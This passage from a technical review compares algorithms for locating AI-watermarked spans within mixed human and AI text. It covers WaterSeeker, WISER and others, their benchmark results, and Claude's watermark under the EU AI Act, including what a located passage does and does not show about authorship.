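WaterSeeker has the same weakness, since it also allows every span the same one-in-a-million chance of a false positive. A threshold that depends on length could improve both methods on long, weak passages without adding running time. *Optimal detection of a jump in the intensity of a Poisson process* (2012) reports that, in a closely related problem, a well-chosen subset of windows is enough for optimal detection if the thresholds vary with window length. That fits the small difference between WinMax-1 and WinMax-50.

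WinMax also combines the token scores in only one way. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) cites a proof that a different family of tests is optimal for Aar text that a person has edited. WinMax is a useful reference point for WaterSeeker, which comes within a few percentage points of it, but a detector that combines the scores differently could outperform both.

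### Limitations that Pan and colleagues state

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two models, both small, because of limited resources. They expect WaterSeeker to do worse on very short or weakly watermarked passages, and suggest improving the first stage or using context as possible remedies. A better first stage would not help with passages that contain too little evidence of a watermark to detect even when the test covers exactly the right text.

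The third limitation is that the parameters were set by hand, based on observations, and good values may differ from one setting to another. WaterSeeker proposes automatic tuning, possibly with machine learning. If the values were chosen on the same documents used for the comparison, the reported accuracy is probably a little too high for new documents.

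## Text written by people and AI together: later tests, rival methods and watermarks in use

Pan and colleagues tested WaterSeeker mainly on long documents with a single AI-generated passage. People who write with AI often mix their own text and the AI's more finely, for example by pasting in several generated passages or having a model rewrite some of their sentences. Bonnerjee and colleagues, the statisticians who developed WISER, ran the most detailed outside test of WaterSeeker on documents with several AI-generated passages.

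### Five passages in one document

Six language models, with between 125 million and 8 billion parameters, each continued 200 news articles for 2,500 tokens. The watermark was on for five stretches of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 tokens, and off in between. These are the results for the Aar watermark:

| Model | WISER, IoU | WaterSeeker, IoU | WaterSeeker, precision | WaterSeeker, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
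| OPT-125M | 0.950 | 0.502 | 0.820 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.938 | 0.515 | 0.820 | 0.794 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.966 | 0.508 | 0.812 | 0.763 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 0.960 | 0.501 | 0.845 | 0.698 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.947 | 0.469 | 0.854 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.971 | 0.469 | 0.846 | 0.564 |

Precision here is the share of reported spans that overlap a true passage. Recall is the number of those spans divided by five.

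WISER divides the text into blocks of about √n tokens, which makes 50 blocks of 50 tokens here. It keeps the blocks whose total score is above a threshold, set so that 95% of clean documents have no block above it. It then joins neighboring blocks, drops groups that are too short, and widens the remaining regions. To find the exact boundaries, it estimates how far the average token score in these regions exceeds the clean-text average. It subtracts the clean-text average and half of this excess from every token score. Clean tokens then score below zero on average and watermarked tokens above zero, so a span's total is highest when it matches the watermarked passage.

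WaterSeeker sets its boundaries by nearly the same rule, although it looks for the most significant span. A span of W tokens with a total surplus of S has a z-score proportional to S/√W. Adding a token at the edge raises this score if the token's surplus is more than about S/(2W), half the span's average. The large difference in IoU therefore probably comes from which regions the two algorithms search, not from how they refine the ends.

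WaterSeeker's relative cut-off is a likely cause. Watermarked tokens make up 40% of these documents, compared with 2% in the 10,000-token example. With a KGW watermark that turns 75% of the tokens green, the mean window score would be about 0.60 instead of 0.505. Even if the 20 highest windows still averaged 0.85, the cut-off would rise from 0.68 to 0.725. A window would then need 37 green tokens instead of 34, and only 64% of the windows inside the passages would reach the cut-off, down from 90%. The first stage would start its regions later and end them earlier, and the second stage can't restore the missing tokens.

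Two further tests by Bonnerjee and colleagues, each with a single KGW passage in 500 tokens of text, fit this explanation. When the watermark was strong (δ = 2) and the passage made up 20% of the text, WaterSeeker scored best of all the methods. When the watermark was weak (δ = 1) and the passage made up 80%, only WISER still did well. The tests changed strength and share together, so they can't separate the two effects. Pan and colleagues found only a small penalty for a high watermarked share in their own tests with short documents, so the cut-off may not account for the whole gap.

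Bonnerjee and colleagues instead blame the false candidates that a single high token score can create, but their results for 500-token documents don't support this. WaterSeeker's precision was at least 0.97 with all four watermarks and six models, including in the tests they cite as examples of the problem. Its weakness was recall, which ranged from 0.65 to 0.91.

The precision and recall in the table imply between 0.5 and 0.9 false spans per 2,500-token document, while Pan and colleagues' version flagged only 1% of clean documents four times as long. A looser threshold or some other change in the setup would explain the difference better than the design of the first stage.

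WaterSeeker also performed about as well as WISER in one of the 500-token tests, with an IoU of 0.590 compared with 0.586 for WISER. That test used text from Mistral 7B and the inverse watermark, a scheme that, like Aar, replaces the random numbers used in sampling. At 2,500 tokens, however, WaterSeeker had its worst results with the inverse watermark. Its IoU on Llama 3 text was 0.093, compared with 0.933 for WISER.

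For documents with several passages, WISER is clearly the better choice on this evidence. It is still unclear which method is better when watermarked text is sparse, the case WaterSeeker was built for, because watermarked text made up at least 20% of the documents in these accuracy comparisons. WISER's guarantee of finding every passage also applies only when passages exceed a minimum length, which grows with the document. With blocks of √n tokens, this minimum is an unspecified constant times √n · log n, which is about 920 for a 10,000-token document. Bonnerjee and colleagues stress that this condition is sufficient and not a practical limit. But a 200-token passage in such a document would fill only one or two of WISER's 100-token blocks, and the step that drops short groups might remove it.

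### Passages with small gaps

Another test in the WaterSeeker paper placed five watermarked 60-token passages only 30 tokens apart, which is closer to a text that a person and a model take turns writing. All methods did worse on this test. WaterSeeker joins outlying windows up to 100 tokens apart, so it will usually treat the five passages as one region.

This helps detection. If 75% of the watermarked tokens are green, a single 60-token passage has an expected z-score of only 3.9, which is below the threshold of 4.75, while the whole 420-token stretch, including the gaps, has an expected z-score of 7.3. But WaterSeeker would then report the person's sentences as part of the watermarked span, so the IoU could be at most about 0.71.

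### Edited passages

Bonnerjee and colleagues also replaced, inserted or deleted tokens at random in text with the Aar watermark, at rates of 10% and 25%. WaterSeeker's precision stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, and its recall was between 0.28 and 0.36.

WaterSeeker's reported recall of about one-third may be too low because of a calculation error. The comparison includes an "oracle" that is told the true number of passages, and even its recall was only 0.39 to 0.40. In all four tests, the oracle's recall equals 0.4 times its precision. That ratio would result from dividing the hits by five when the documents contained two passages, as they did in the similar 500-token setting. If that happened, WaterSeeker's true recall was about 0.7 to 0.9.

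WaterSeeker's IoU was 0.25 to 0.28, compared with 0.35 to 0.83 for WISER. These figures should also be treated with caution. On OPT-125M text, the oracle's Rand index, which measures how well two ways of dividing a text agree, rose from 0.66 to 0.92 when the edits became heavier, even though editing should make the passages harder to locate.

Zhao and colleagues ran edit tests with their own search methods, using Aar, KGW and Unigram, a watermark with one fixed green list for all positions. They randomly swapped or deleted 20% of the words, or had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the passages. The average IoU afterwards was:

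| Edit | KGW | Aar | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping words | 0.095 | 0.325 | 0.472 |
| Deleting words | 0.269 | 0.613 | 0.475 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.032 | 0.090 | 0.218 |

Swapping does much less damage to Unigram because a word stays green wherever it appears. With KGW and Aar, moving a word changes the context that determines the scores of the words after it. Paraphrasing replaces the words, so it removes most of the evidence whichever search method the detector uses.

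### Other ways to search

Zhao and colleagues (ACL, July 2025) use one method to detect a watermark and another to locate it. The first, the geometric cover detector, divides the text into adjoining blocks of 32 tokens, then of 64, 128 and so on, and tests every block. A 10,000-token document needs about 620 tests. Any passage contains a block at least a quarter of its length, except for short passages, which may not contain even a 32-token block. A block with a quarter of the passage's tokens has half its expected z-score, so the score for a 200-token passage could drop from an expected 7.1 to about 3.5 in the worst case.

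The second method, the adaptive online locator, estimates the expected score at every token by averaging over neighborhoods of different sizes. It treats the text as a loop, starts from ten random points to avoid errors at the ends, and marks the tokens whose average estimate exceeds a threshold. In one test, it took 2.18 seconds per document and reached an IoU of 0.718, while WinMax took about an hour and reached 0.980. It can also locate several passages, and its average IoU was 0.802 for three 300-token passages in 6,000 tokens.

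In Bonnerjee and colleagues' main Aar test, this locator had a higher IoU than WaterSeeker with all six models, but between 46% and 85% of the spans it reported were false. It found nothing on KGW text, although Zhao and colleagues had measured IoUs of 0.57 to 0.72 for that watermark. A threshold carried over from Aar could explain this. Zhao and colleagues show an Aar example with a threshold of 1.3, which an average of KGW scores cannot reach because each score is 0 or 1. If Bonnerjee and colleagues did run this locator with unsuitable settings, unsuitable settings may also have lowered WaterSeeker's results.

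In *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, Li, Liu and Li (2025) look for the points where a text switches between watermarked and unwatermarked. They slide a 20-token window along the text and compare its score under the real key with its scores under 99 random keys, which gives a p-value at every position. The p-values cluster near 0 in watermarked text and spread evenly between 0 and 1 elsewhere, so the algorithm searches for places where their distribution changes.

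The method also gives more weight to tokens with a low probability under the language model, because the watermark had more influence on them. For Aar, a token with probability p gets a weight of (1 − p)/p, which is 9 for a probability of 10% and 0.11 for one of 90%. This uses the evidence more efficiently than WaterSeeker's plain sum, but the detector has to run the language model on the text to estimate the probabilities. Li and colleagues tested mostly watermarked texts of about 500 tokens with unwatermarked stretches inserted or substituted, as when a person revises a model's draft. An earlier version of their approach had an IoU of 0.38 to 0.46 in Bonnerjee and colleagues' main Aar test, lower than WaterSeeker's.

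TextSeal, from May 2026, also offers localized detection. All these searches assume that the watermarked tokens form continuous passages. Blanchet and colleagues proved in August 2026 that locating scattered watermarked tokens is harder than detecting that some exist.

Suppose 1,000 of a document's 10,000 tokens carry a KGW watermark, spread evenly through the text, and 75% of them are green. A test on the full text would almost certainly detect the watermark, since the expected z-score is 5.0. But only 750 of the roughly 5,250 green tokens are watermarked, so a detector that labelled a token as watermarked just because it was green would be wrong six times out of seven. WaterSeeker would not suit this document, because no region stands out from the rest.

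### Claude's watermark and the EU marking duty

Text watermarks were mostly a research subject when WaterSeeker came out. Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has required AI providers that serve the European market to mark AI-generated content. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 14, 2026), new Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region.

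Axios reported in August, in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, that providers had until December 2 to make older models comply. Anthropic's list of watermarked models now includes Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Axios also said OpenAI was then focusing its marking on images and audio, so a search for text watermarks might find nothing in ChatGPT's output.

Anthropic says detection doesn't work well on short samples, and that factual passages and code carry less of the watermark. A short factual paragraph in a long report is therefore hard for any search method to find.

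In August, Anthropic promised a detection API "soon", but it is still available only in a private preview. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organizations among those who can apply. Companies that must check their own Claude output under the Act are also eligible. On November 20, Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still can't test for the mark.

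### What WaterSeeker would need

WaterSeeker needs token scores, which only someone with the provider's key can compute. Anthropic could run the search itself and return the locations, or give the scores to a trusted organization. Anthropic has good reason to keep the key secret, since anyone who had it could forge the watermark or edit a text until the watermark disappeared.

A user with access only to a yes-or-no detector could do a rough search by submitting overlapping pieces of a document. A 10,000-token document would take 99 queries if each piece were 200 tokens long and a new piece started every 100 tokens. At least one piece would contain 150 tokens of any 200-token passage. If 75% of the passage's tokens were green, that piece would have an expected z-score of at least 5.3. This would work only if the detector accepted such short texts and used a threshold strict enough to limit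 false positives across 99 tests.

The second requirement is a score with a known distribution in clean text, so that the algorithm can set its threshold. SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a tournament among candidates drawn from the model, can provide one. In every round, each candidate has a random 0 or 1 determined by the key and the preceding tokens, and the candidate with the higher value wins. A simple detector averages these values over the tokens in the text. The expected average in clean text is 0.5. With 30 rounds, a 200-token span has 6,000 values, so the average has a standard deviation of about 0.0065. WaterSeeker could use this average in both stages.

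The version announced in Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* detects the watermark with a classifier. A trained classifier may use the evidence better than a plain average, but no standard formula describes its scores on unwatermarked text. To use it, WaterSeeker would need a threshold estimated from a large sample of unwatermarked documents and calibrated separately for different span lengths.

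Neither Pan and colleagues nor Bonnerjee and colleagues tested WaterSeeker on SynthID-Text. The algorithm should work in principle, perhaps with different settings, but its accuracy on Claude's output is unknown.

Each provider has its own key, so someone who doesn't know which AI wrote a passage must run a separate search for each key. Each extra search raises the chance of a false alarm. If one search wrongly flags 1.7% of clean documents, as WaterSeeker did for KGW with Llama 2, five independent searches would together flag about 8%. Keeping the total at 1.7% would require a stricter threshold for every search, which would miss more short passages. Li and colleagues leave documents with several providers' watermarks to future work.

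### What a located passage shows about authorship

If WaterSeeker correctly flags tokens 5,001 to 5,200 of a document, a model probably chose many of the words in that span, but a person may have written the original. Anthropic states that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout because Claude chooses every word, even though the ideas and structure are someone else's.

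Proofreading usually leaves a much weaker watermark. When a person asks Claude to correct an essay, Claude generates the whole text again, but it copies most of the words and has no real choice about them. If the model freely chooses 5% of the tokens in a 1,000-token essay, and a KGW watermark makes 75% of those green, the expected z-score is 0.8, far too low for detection. If the model rewrites 40% of the tokens, the expected score is 6.3 and the essay would usually be flagged.

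In the rewritten essay, 60% of the tokens are green. A model that wrote the whole essay could produce the same share if the subject left it little choice of words. WaterSeeker receives only the token scores, so it can't reliably distinguish these two cases. Better localization wouldn't solve this, because the reported span could be exactly right in both.

This matters most when someone uses the result as evidence of misconduct. If a school lets students use Claude to improve their wording but not to write their essays, it couldn't enforce that rule with a watermark search. It would need other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a record of the conversation with Claude. A rule against any substantial use of Claude would be easier to check, at least for long passages.

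Failure to detect a watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Anthropic says Claude's text can escape detection if it is heavily edited, paraphrased, mixed with other writing, or generated by a model that did not yet have the watermark. Of these cases, a search like WaterSeeker helps only with mixed text.
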